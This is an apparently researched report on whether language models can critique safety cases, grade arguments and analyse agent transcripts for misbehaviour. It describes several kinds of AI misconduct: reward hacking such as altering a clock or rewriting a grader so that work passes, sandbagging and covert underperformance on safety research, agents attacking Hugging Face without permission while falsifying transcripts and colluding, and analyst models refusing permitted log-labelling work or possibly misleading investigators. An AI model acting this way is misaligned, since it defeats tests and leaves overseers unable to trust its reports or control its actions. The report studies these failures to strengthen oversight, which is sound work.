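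METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence came from outside Anthropic's argument, and METR said it would have been less confident without it.

Later reviews reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology of the August report but affirmed that risk was low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible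 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In its two sabotage reviews, METR rated each issue as minor, significant or critical according to how much it affected the main conclusion, and found no critical issues. A model that only lists objections to a safety case leaves out these ratings. A decision-maker needs them more than a longer list, but the defeater studies didn't test whether models can assign them.

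### What a model could find by reading

Some of METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 report needed only careful reading, while others depended on information that Anthropic had not published. The examples below are sorted by what someone would need to raise each objection.

| What the objector needs | METR's objection |
|---|---|
| The report itself | Anthropic never says how much misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals |
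| Other public documents | The survey result leaves out the five changed answers, which appear in the model's system card |
| METR's own tests | METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, though it didn't check both in the same way |
| Private answers from Anthropic | Training may have changed too much since Opus 4.5 for that model's good behaviour to be reassuring |

Of the six significant issues in METR's review, five are mainly about what the report says, leaves out or relies on. One of these is that Anthropic had dropped its 2025 report's assumption that no other major developer uses a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. The sixth issue, that known misbehaviour suggests there is more to find, rests partly on METR's tests and private correspondence. METR said that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

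A strong model with the report and its companion documents could therefore, in principle, have found most of the serious objections. Whether it would have is unclear, because these objections look more obvious now that METR has written them down.

Outsiders do find objections like these in public documents. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, the model's internal signals linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema found almost nothing in the card about the size of the effect or whether it made the model behave better or worse. In March, METR had recommended investigating this.

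A language model could easily raise evaluation awareness as an objection to any AI safety case without reading the case. A useful critic would cite the 43% figure and notice that the size and direction of the effect were missing.

Some objections depend on facts that are not public. During the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to hide misaligned reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

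No one could have discovered that by reading, but a language model might have asked about it. A test of AI critics should therefore credit them for asking the developer good questions as well as for raising objections.

A critic limited to the text will also raise objections that the developer can answer. METR originally had a significant issue with Anthropic's scan of Opus 4.6's training environments, which used Opus 4.5 to look for incentives to seek power. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic privately described further scans and some human checks. When Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. An earlier draft of the 2025 review had six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, about twice as many as the final version. METR's list is therefore an imperfect answer key for grading a language model's objections, because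 it depends on when METR wrote it and what Anthropic had told METR by then.

The October review of Anthropic's August report would make a fairer comparison, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Researchers could give a model the same document and ask experts to judge both sets of objections without knowing who wrote which. Anthropic has already tried something similar in its August report, which includes a section where Claude reviews the misalignment assessment.

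Vague claims are harder for both people and models to criticise. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. METR complained that the Opus 4.6 report had few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. If Model M's developer claims only that M is "very unlikely" to help a novice, a critic can do little more than ask what would count against the claim. But one success would refute a prediction that M will fail any hacking task that takes an expert more than four hours.

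## Grading a whole argument and giving it a confidence

A decision-maker with a list of objections to a safety case still has to judge whether the case is good enough. Language models can help by grading the whole case or estimating the probability that its top claim is true. But different models have graded the same cases differently, and nobody has yet checked a model's probabilities against how real safety claims turned out.

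### Kelly's four stages

Human reviewers have a standard procedure, which comes from the safety engineer Tim Kelly. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) sets out its four stages, which would look like this for Model M:

1. Comprehension. Find the claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. The reviewer should be able to name the top claim and the three sub-claims under it.
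2. Well-formedness. Look for structural errors, such as a claim with nothing beneath it or a circular argument. It would be circular to argue that the test represents real attacks because M, which is harmless, failed it.
3. Expressive sufficiency. Check that the case explains enough for a reader to follow it, including who counts as a novice.
4. Criticism and defeat. Decide whether the premises are strong enough, taken together, to support the conclusion.

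The standard lists six things to check in the fourth stage. The evidence should cover the whole claim, bear on it directly and concern the right version of the system. Separate pieces of evidence should be independent. The claim shouldn't be too narrow to be useful, like "The system is safe on Tuesdays", and the conclusion should still hold if the evidence changes slightly.

The stages get harder, and a reviewer who gets stuck at one may as well stop there. The standard adds a fifth step, in which the reviewer opens the cited documents and checks that they exist and support the claims. In Model M's case, the ten-second limit appears only in the logs, so the reviewer would find it at this step.

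### 960 machine reviews

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, turned Kelly's four stages into prompts, but not the fifth step. Each prompt explained GSN, supplied a safety or security case as indented text, and asked for a review at one stage and a grade from 1 (perfect) to 5 (full of errors). There were three versions. The first was a plain request, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also added an example of a finished review. The instructions told the model to record problems in a fixed form, which for Model M might produce this:

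```
Issue(G3, "Testers drew out Model M's full ability")
Description(I1, G3, "No evidence supports this goal")
Suggest(I1, G3, "Add the record of tools, prompts and attempts")
```

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They reviewed four cases written by people, covering an infusion pump, an instant-messaging server, the Baidu Apollo component and another car system. (Two of the researchers had helped write the Apollo case.)

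- 4 models × 4 cases × 4 stages × 3 prompts × 5 runs = 960 reviews

The models' average grades were similar, but the models agreed on individual grades about as often as they would have by chance. For every model, stage and prompt, the average was between 2.5 and 3.75, which Yu and colleagues read as "moderately correct". When they calculated Fleiss' kappa for each of the twelve combinations of stage and prompt, the values ran from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were below zero.

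Averages can easily hide this kind of disagreement:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

These two judges have the same average grade but never agree on a case, and their kappa is −1. They would give opposite advice about which cases to approve.

The models in the study may have ranked the cases similarly despite the low kappas. Fleiss' kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so a judge who ranks the cases the same way as the others but always marks one point harder will lower it. DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest of the four models. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the grades are 3, and each value here covers only four cases. Still, one model's grade was a poor guide to another's.

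Yu and colleagues also judged the reviews themselves. Two assessors used a sample to agree on guidelines, and then one rated all 960 reviews on three scales, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Informativeness is how concrete a review's explanations are, coherence is how free it is of false or invented statements, and usefulness is how much it would help the developer. The table shows the averages over the four stages, first for the plain prompt and then for the prompt with instructions and an example.

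| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 2.8 | 4.4 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 → 1.3 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 3.9 → 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 → 1.2 | 2.4 → 1.9 | 3.4 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 → 1.5 | 2.8 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 3.6 |

The fuller prompt made the reviews much more specific, but it hardly improved the accuracy of the two GPT models' reviews. This is a problem because readers tend to take specific detail as a sign that the reviewer has found something.

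All four models sometimes invented details, including GSN elements that weren't in the case. Gemini made a subtler mistake with the infusion pump's safety case, which accidentally uses the label G3 for two goals, one about giving too much of a drug and one about giving too little. Only the goal about giving too much lacks support, but Gemini reported that both did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the unsupported goal.

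Yu and colleagues had no reference reviews to compare with, but anyone can count the duplicated labels, so they work like planted flaws. The models usually found at least half of the duplicates but didn't reliably find them all, which a few lines of ordinary code would do. The models did best overall at well-formedness, the stage that least needs a language model.

The models were least useful at the expressive sufficiency stage, where they raised objections about cited documents that the researchers hadn't given them. Some of the objections at the fourth stage were also weak. Yu and colleagues present one by DeepSeek-R1 as a success, but the objection is only that certain test logs may not support two of the goals if they don't cover both design and operation. That would be true of any logs cited for both purposes.

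All four models are now well out of date, and newer ones would presumably invent less. More importantly, the study included no deliberately weakened safety case. Nearly everything got about a 3, so it's hard to know whether a terrible case would have got a 5.

### From grades to probabilities

A decision-maker can't work out how likely a system is to be safe from a grade of 3 or a phrase like "very low risk". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. The paper also warns that numbers can mislead. Engineers were worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather before the Challenger disaster, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

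The simplest way to get a confidence for the whole argument is to put a probability on each sub-claim and combine them. Suppose reviewers are 98% sure of Model M's result claim, 85% sure of the elicitation claim and 80% sure of the representativeness claim.

- Product: 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.67
- Sum of doubts: 1 − (0.02 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 0.63

Multiplying the confidences in the three claims assumes that the claims are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower bound on confidence in the top claim however the three claims are related, as long as the top claim follows from all three together.

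Confidence falls quickly with either method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both to one part of a cyber inability case, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Seven components of this claim need a probability, and reviewers would have to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the claim. The claim is only a small part of a full safety case.

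These methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods in their earlier work, but no longer recommend them for general use. Their new approach asks why a claim has several sub-claims:

- If every step has to succeed, as with detecting an attack and then shutting the AI down, the older methods can still be appropriate.
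- If the sub-claims cover separate parts of the problem, take a weighted average. With 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk in three parts, and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in them, the total is 90.5%.
- If the sub-claims are independent reasons to believe the same thing, multiply the doubts. Reviewers who are 95% sure of a claim from testing and 90% sure of it from analysing the code have a combined doubt of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so their confidence is 99.5%.

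The third rule is the most attractive to a developer and the easiest to abuse. If two sub-claims each have 49% confidence, the rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply the result by the reviewers' confidence that the evidence is independent and sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The method is cautious, but oddly, adding good evidence can lower the total.

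A Bayesian network handles dependence more directly. It is a diagram whose arrows show which facts influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. Suppose reviewers are initially 70% sure that M lacks the hacking skill, and think there is a 10% chance that the software is faulty. They think a skilled M would have a 5% chance of failing the test if the software worked, but would certainly fail if it was faulty. An unskilled M would fail either way.

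When M fails a test, confidence that it lacks the skill rises from 70% to 94%. A second failure raises it to 96% if both tests ran on the same software, and to 99% if they ran on different software with independent chances of a fault. The drawback is that somebody has to supply all these probabilities, and a real safety case would need a great many.

Assurance 2.0, the broader method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, treats such numbers as secondary. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess a case from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, challenges from critics, and leftover risks. The logic has to be sound before anyone calculates a probability. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above it unsupported, regardless of the calculated probability.

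Reviewers using the method also state how much each piece of evidence changed their minds. If they were already 95% sure that M was harmless and became 96% sure after the failed test, little of their confidence came from the test.

Another approach is to count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that nine of ten defeaters are resolved. If the developer also answered 90 trivial objections from a language model, the score would become 99|100, even with the one serious objection still open.

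Many engineers distrust all these numbers. Barrett and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model to estimate the probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

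The panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, some of whom had months more information. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

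Calibration is only part of forecasting well. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and predicts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The panel's estimates were less extreme than the human ones. That may be good for calibration on questions about world events, but it's a problem for a safety case that needs 99.3% confidence in each component.

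They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in a template for a cyber inability case were to hold up. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worries that serious attacks may go undisclosed, that evaluators may bias tasks under pressure and that aggregated scores may miss real capabilities. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models may scheme and get around fine-tuning.

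If the eight defeaters were independent, these figures would imply about a 0.03% chance that none of them held up. Barrett and colleagues instead use the estimates to help decide which to investigate first. They expect developers to deal with most of the defeaters when turning the template into a real case. The panel did not estimate the probability of the top claim.

Over ten runs, the estimate for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a benefit, and it does make the process easier for outsiders to reproduce. But 50 copies of one model with different job titles can easily share the same mistakes. It's also suspicious that seven very different defeaters all came out at about two in three. The model may just give that estimate for anything that sounds plausible.

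A stronger model with access to the evidence might do much better, but checking its confidence figures would be hard. To tell whether claims it gives 99.3% confidence are true 99.3% of the time and not 97%, researchers would need hundreds of safety claims whose truth later became known. AI safety cases are too new and too few to supply them, whereas forecasting sites have plenty of resolved questions.

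### Consistency and style

Studies of LLM judges in other fields give some idea of how far to trust a grade. One problem is that judges contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models score answers individually and also choose between them in pairs. The models often chose the answer they had scored lower. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most but still did poorly on the harder questions.

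The study suggests that scores are less reliable than comparisons because a judge giving a score relies on a poorly calibrated internal scale, while a comparison gives it some context. A safety team might therefore do better to ask a model which of two drafts is stronger, rather than ask it to mark each one out of five. This would help with revising a safety case, but the better draft may still not be good enough to justify releasing the model it covers.

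Using a bigger or newer judge may not help much either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) made 18 comparisons between one judge and the next size or release in the same family, and only two, both between very small models, showed a statistically significant difference. On one dataset, the best judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for people's agreement with each other. On a second dataset, the best judge's kappa was 0.62 and people's was 0.56.

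Those results look much better than the near-zero kappas in Yu and colleagues' study, though the two measure different things. Agreement between models can also be misleading, since judges may miss the same problems or favour writing from their own model family.

Legal documents are closer to safety cases, because they are long and have to justify a conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a ruling. When a language model graded the answers, its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. The examiners noticed that some of the rulings, especially GPT-4.1's, looked professional enough to impress a non-expert. Claude 4 Sonnet's ruling was the longest, at over 3,500 words, and contained contradictions and invented legal provisions.

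This shows that an argument can be polished without being sound, but not that the polish swayed the model judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies what sways a judge by having models decide hard legal questions after reading arguments from both sides. Some models were more easily persuaded than others. The study has only tentative results on how much of this was due to the arguments' content rather than their form, and it doesn't assess whether the decisions were good.

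A model that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good judge. Some of the smaller models seemed to resist persuasion because they had trouble evaluating competing arguments. A good judge of Model M's case should change its grade when it learns about the ten-second limit, but not when someone only improves the prose.

Researchers could test this with four versions of Model M's safety case, combining either plain or polished prose with either the flawed test or a properly repeated one. If polishing the prose raised the grade by one point and repeating the test raised it by half a point, developers seeking a better grade would have more reason to improve the writing than the evidence.

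## Language models as analysts of other models' behaviour

Much of the evidence in a safety case about a language model consists of transcripts, which are logs of the model's inputs, its outputs and the commands it ran. There are usually too many for people to read, so other models read them and report what they find. These analyst models catch most known cheating, but they raise many false alarms when cheating is rare, and people have trouble checking their broader conclusions.

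The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analyses 6,390 transcripts from the institute's safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long. At thirty pages each, that would be about 190,000 pages.

### From transcripts to a finding

Researchers from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, METR and several other organisations have written a guide to this work. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use the word "scanner" for any automatic way of detecting a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with a list of questions. For Model M, the work would go roughly like this:

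1. Select the transcripts. Decide what the question is, remove incomplete runs, and read some transcripts by hand, especially runs that hit a limit or ended suspiciously fast.
2. Label them. Give a language model definitions and examples, and have it label each transcript, explain the label and cite the relevant lines.
3. Spot-check the labels. People label a sample without seeing the model's answers, and then compare.
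4. Write up the finding. State how often the behaviour occurred, in which tasks, and how reliable the labels are.

Dubois and colleagues use a scanner for refusals in a test of hacking skill as their running example. Refusals matter for a case like Model M's because a model that won't attempt a task will fail it whether or not it has the skill. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. The researchers then had a language model sort the transcripts into honest attempts, partial refusals, quiet avoidance and persistent refusals. At first, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript.

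The scanner's labels eventually matched a researcher's on 99% of a sample of 400. But the same check revealed that some models had given up and claimed the task was unsolvable, which the definition of avoidance didn't cover, so the researchers widened the definition. A scanner can closely match an answer key and still miss behaviour that the person who wrote the key hadn't thought of.

Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Making them cite line numbers reduces this and lets a reviewer check their reports quickly. Line numbers don't help a reviewer find what a scanner missed, so Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of the transcripts in which it found nothing. Suppose a scanner clears 9,900 of Model M's transcripts, and a reviewer reads 300 of those at random and finds nothing wrong. The reviewer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about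 1% of the cleared transcripts are bad (3 / 300), but that could still be up to 99 transcripts.

A second model can help with the checking. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Fable turned short descriptions of bad behaviour into detailed labelling rules, which people revised after trying them on 100 random runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company, then sceptically checked the flagged cases. This should remove some false alarms, but a verifier that sees only flagged cases can't recover what the first model missed. It also can't catch incidents in transcripts that nobody selected, and Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed one this way.

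The finding then goes into the safety case as evidence. The claim that an AI analyst found no time limit in 10,000 transcripts needs the same kind of support as Model M's failed test. The developer has to argue that the analyst had the right transcripts and would have noticed a time limit if there had been one.

### Testing the analysts

Researchers need transcripts with known answers to measure how often AI analysts are right. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these transcripts and confirmed that 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort a test. METR presumes that the 8,229 transcripts outside this reviewed set are harmless, but estimates that about 6% of them have the wrong label.

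Most of the interest is in reward hacking, which is cheating to get a good score without doing the task as intended, and sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than one could. If Model M failed a test by sandbagging, that would be an undercutting defeater for its safety case, because M would have had the skill despite failing.

METR had language models rate each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of either reward hacking or sandbagging. It compared the models at the cut-off where each wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during an evaluation. The best models caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

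Some of the misses were surprising. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster instead changed the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time. The change was plainly visible in the code, and a comment explained it. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them caught a case where OpenAI's o3 spelled out a plan in its reasoning to rewrite the function that graded its work so that it would always pass, and then did so, but they missed some trickier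 cases.

The result for reward hacking is good, but it applies only to cheating that somebody had already found. METR found its examples by looking into odd scores, searching for keywords and having models sort transcripts, so the collection probably contains little of the cheating that those methods miss. METR also found only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, so the difference between catching 95% and 98% of them is three transcripts.

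The result for sandbagging has hardly changed in a year, even with newer models. This may be because the evidence often isn't in the transcript. Cheating leaves traces in the code, while a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, the monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging but not noticeably worse at detecting reward hacking.

The sandbagging examples are also easier to detect than real ones might be. METR looked for natural examples and found none of the severe kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. Another model then edited the reasoning to hide the instruction, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". A model trying to hide its abilities might not state its intent so openly. METR warns against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging.

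*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Black-box methods failed when a model imitated a weaker one well.

Hall and Thompson also tried two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. They suspect a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Refusals like these could seriously undermine a safety review, because software that records a refusal as "nothing found" will clear the transcripts that looked most dangerous to the analyst model.

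### When misbehaviour is rare

About 62% of the transcripts that people reviewed for METR's collection contain the behaviour of interest. The share would be far lower in ordinary use, so false alarms could outnumber correct detections, as they did with links between claims.

Suppose Model M's developer has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad. An AI analyst catches 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

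- Bad transcripts flagged: 0.98 × 1,000 = 980
- Harmless transcripts flagged: 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950
- Share of flags that are right: 980 / (980 + 4,950) ≈ 17%

So about five in six flags are false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 990 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work, compared with eight years to read all 100,000 transcripts at the same speed. The reviewer would find nearly all the bad transcripts but miss 20. If only 0.1% of the transcripts were bad, 98 of the 5,093 flags would be correct, or about one in 52.

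A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more bad transcripts. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't good enough when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

The reason is that errors can be corrected for in a total even when nobody knows which individual flags are wrong. The analyst flagged 5.93% of the transcripts. If the developer knows its detection rate and false positive rate, simple algebra gives the true share:

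- Share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)
- For Model M: (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01

This recovers the 1% without anyone checking the flags, but the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. If the true rate was 4% and the developer thought it was 5%, the real share of bad transcripts would be about 2%, twice the estimate. METR's collection has 1,014 harmless transcripts that people have reviewed. If the false positive rate measured on those is 5%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.3%, and the estimate for Model M would then range from zero to 2.4%.

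Having people check a random sample of the flags works much better. If a reviewer reads 400 of the 5,930 flagged transcripts, about 66 will be bad. After allowing for chance and for the 2% of bad transcripts that the analyst misses, the reviewer can estimate that about 0.8% to 1.2% of all transcripts are bad. If the reviewer instead read 400 transcripts chosen at random from the full set, only about four would be bad, and the estimate would range from roughly 0.3% to 2.5%.

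This estimate is also still fairly accurate if the analyst is worse than expected. If the analyst catches 80% of the bad transcripts instead of 98%, the estimate is about 0.8%, which is wrong but not badly wrong. The estimate fails if the analyst almost never flags some kind of misbehaviour, because a sample of the flags would contain almost none of it.

Whether an estimate is enough depends on the claim. An AI analyst with some human checking can support a claim about a rate, such as "Model M ignores its instructions in fewer than 2% of runs". But a single attack would disprove "Model M has never attacked a real system", and that attack could be in one of the 20 transcripts the analyst missed.

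### Six days at OpenAI

The most demanding published test of AI analysts so far was an investigation of a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour.

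The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. OpenAI provided free model access, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth, or about $300 per transcript.

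Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. For each of twelve behaviours, the model went through every transcript in pieces, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts with questions, and wrote reports. The investigators checked as much of this work as they could.

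This only partly solved the reading problem, because the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve behaviours, the investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of what the final searches produced.

The agents did well at a task with checkable answers. To test whether their set of transcripts was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for whoever wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. This search would take a person a very long time, but anyone can check an answer by opening the transcript at the right place.

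Broader questions went less well:

- An agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search aimed at this found at least 96 such transcripts, but still missed several.

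The answers also depended heavily on definitions. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser searches that also counted some other kinds of tampering put the figure at around 50%. A safety case that quoted either number without its definition would be misleading.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people could not have done the work in six days without AI, and the practical alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread.

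### Whose side the analyst takes

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, since the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the message board where other agents taking part in the attack had approved the change.

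A model's account of a transcript can be accurate in every detail and still give the wrong impression, so checking its citations won't reveal the problem. A transcript contains many of the agent's own reasons for what it did, and a model that summarises it will tend to repeat them. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their prompts. For Model M, a developer could have one analyst argue that a transcript shows misbehaviour and another argue that it doesn't, then have a person read the passages they disagree about.

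METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately misled them. The investigators saw no specific case of lying, but weren't confident that they would have detected one. They had reason to worry because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They also thought that reading the transcripts might make the model more likely to consider colluding with other agents. The investigation involved circular trust, because a model supplied evidence about an incident in which copies of it took part. Hall and Thompson have begun to study the related question of whether a model fairly audits other models from its own company.

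Spot-checks with planted examples of misbehaviour would expose a careless analyst. They offer less protection against a deceptive one, which could report everything that looked planted and leave out the one transcript that showed real misbehaviour.

The worry applies to GPT-6 Astra, one of the models Hall and Thompson used as auditors, as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that Astra quietly does worse work on safety research. If it does the same when it reads transcripts, its detection rate on labelled examples may not carry over to investigations where nobody knows the answer.

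Transcripts may also be getting less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the newest systems. A better analyst would not fix this, because it can only report what the transcript contains.

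## Whether AI critics and debaters help people judge

A person usually still has to decide whether to accept a safety case, however much of the reading and grading AI does. Experiments suggest that people are harder to mislead when a second AI criticises the first one's argument than when they hear only one side. But the gains are modest, and sometimes people would have done better to accept the AI's answer.

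Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. It works if checking a flaw is easier than finding it. In Model M's safety case, someone might have to read thousands of pages of logs to discover the ten-second limit on M's commands. Once an AI critic points to the right line, anyone can confirm the limit in a minute. Supporters also hope the method will keep working as models improve, because the critic should improve along with the model it criticises.

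### From one critique to a debate

The simplest method is a single critique, in which one model makes an argument, another criticises it, and a person or a weaker model reads both and decides. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds. This is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because the opponent can expose the lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most experiments, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A regulator reading a safety case that the developer's AI wrote is also in that position.

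A debate about Model M might start from the top claim, that M cannot give a novice meaningful help with a severe cyberattack, which is too broad for the judge to settle directly. The debater defending the safety case breaks it into the result, elicitation and representativeness claims. The opponent accepts the result claim but attacks the elicitation claim, arguing that M never had time to finish a network scan. The defender answers that M would have failed anyway, and cites a task in which M had already chosen the wrong machine to attack. The opponent says it was the right machine. The judge then only has to read one page of the log to check which machine M chose.

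If M chose the right machine, the opponent wins. The method relies on both debaters steering towards the points that matter most, so that the result on one page indicates who would have won if the judge had read everything. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Go, where a single game follows only one path through the possible moves but is still evidence of which player is better.

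They also describe how a defender could trick a judge who sees only one page, by using "full ability" to mean one thing in the elicitation claim and something broader in the top claim. Each step would look fine by itself, but the argument would be invalid.

### People as judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early work on critiques. Studies in 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also made up flaws. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics will keep up as models grow.

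In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), competitive human debaters argued about a story the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. But those judges had no strong opinions beforehand, whereas someone reviewing a safety case may well expect the model to be safe.

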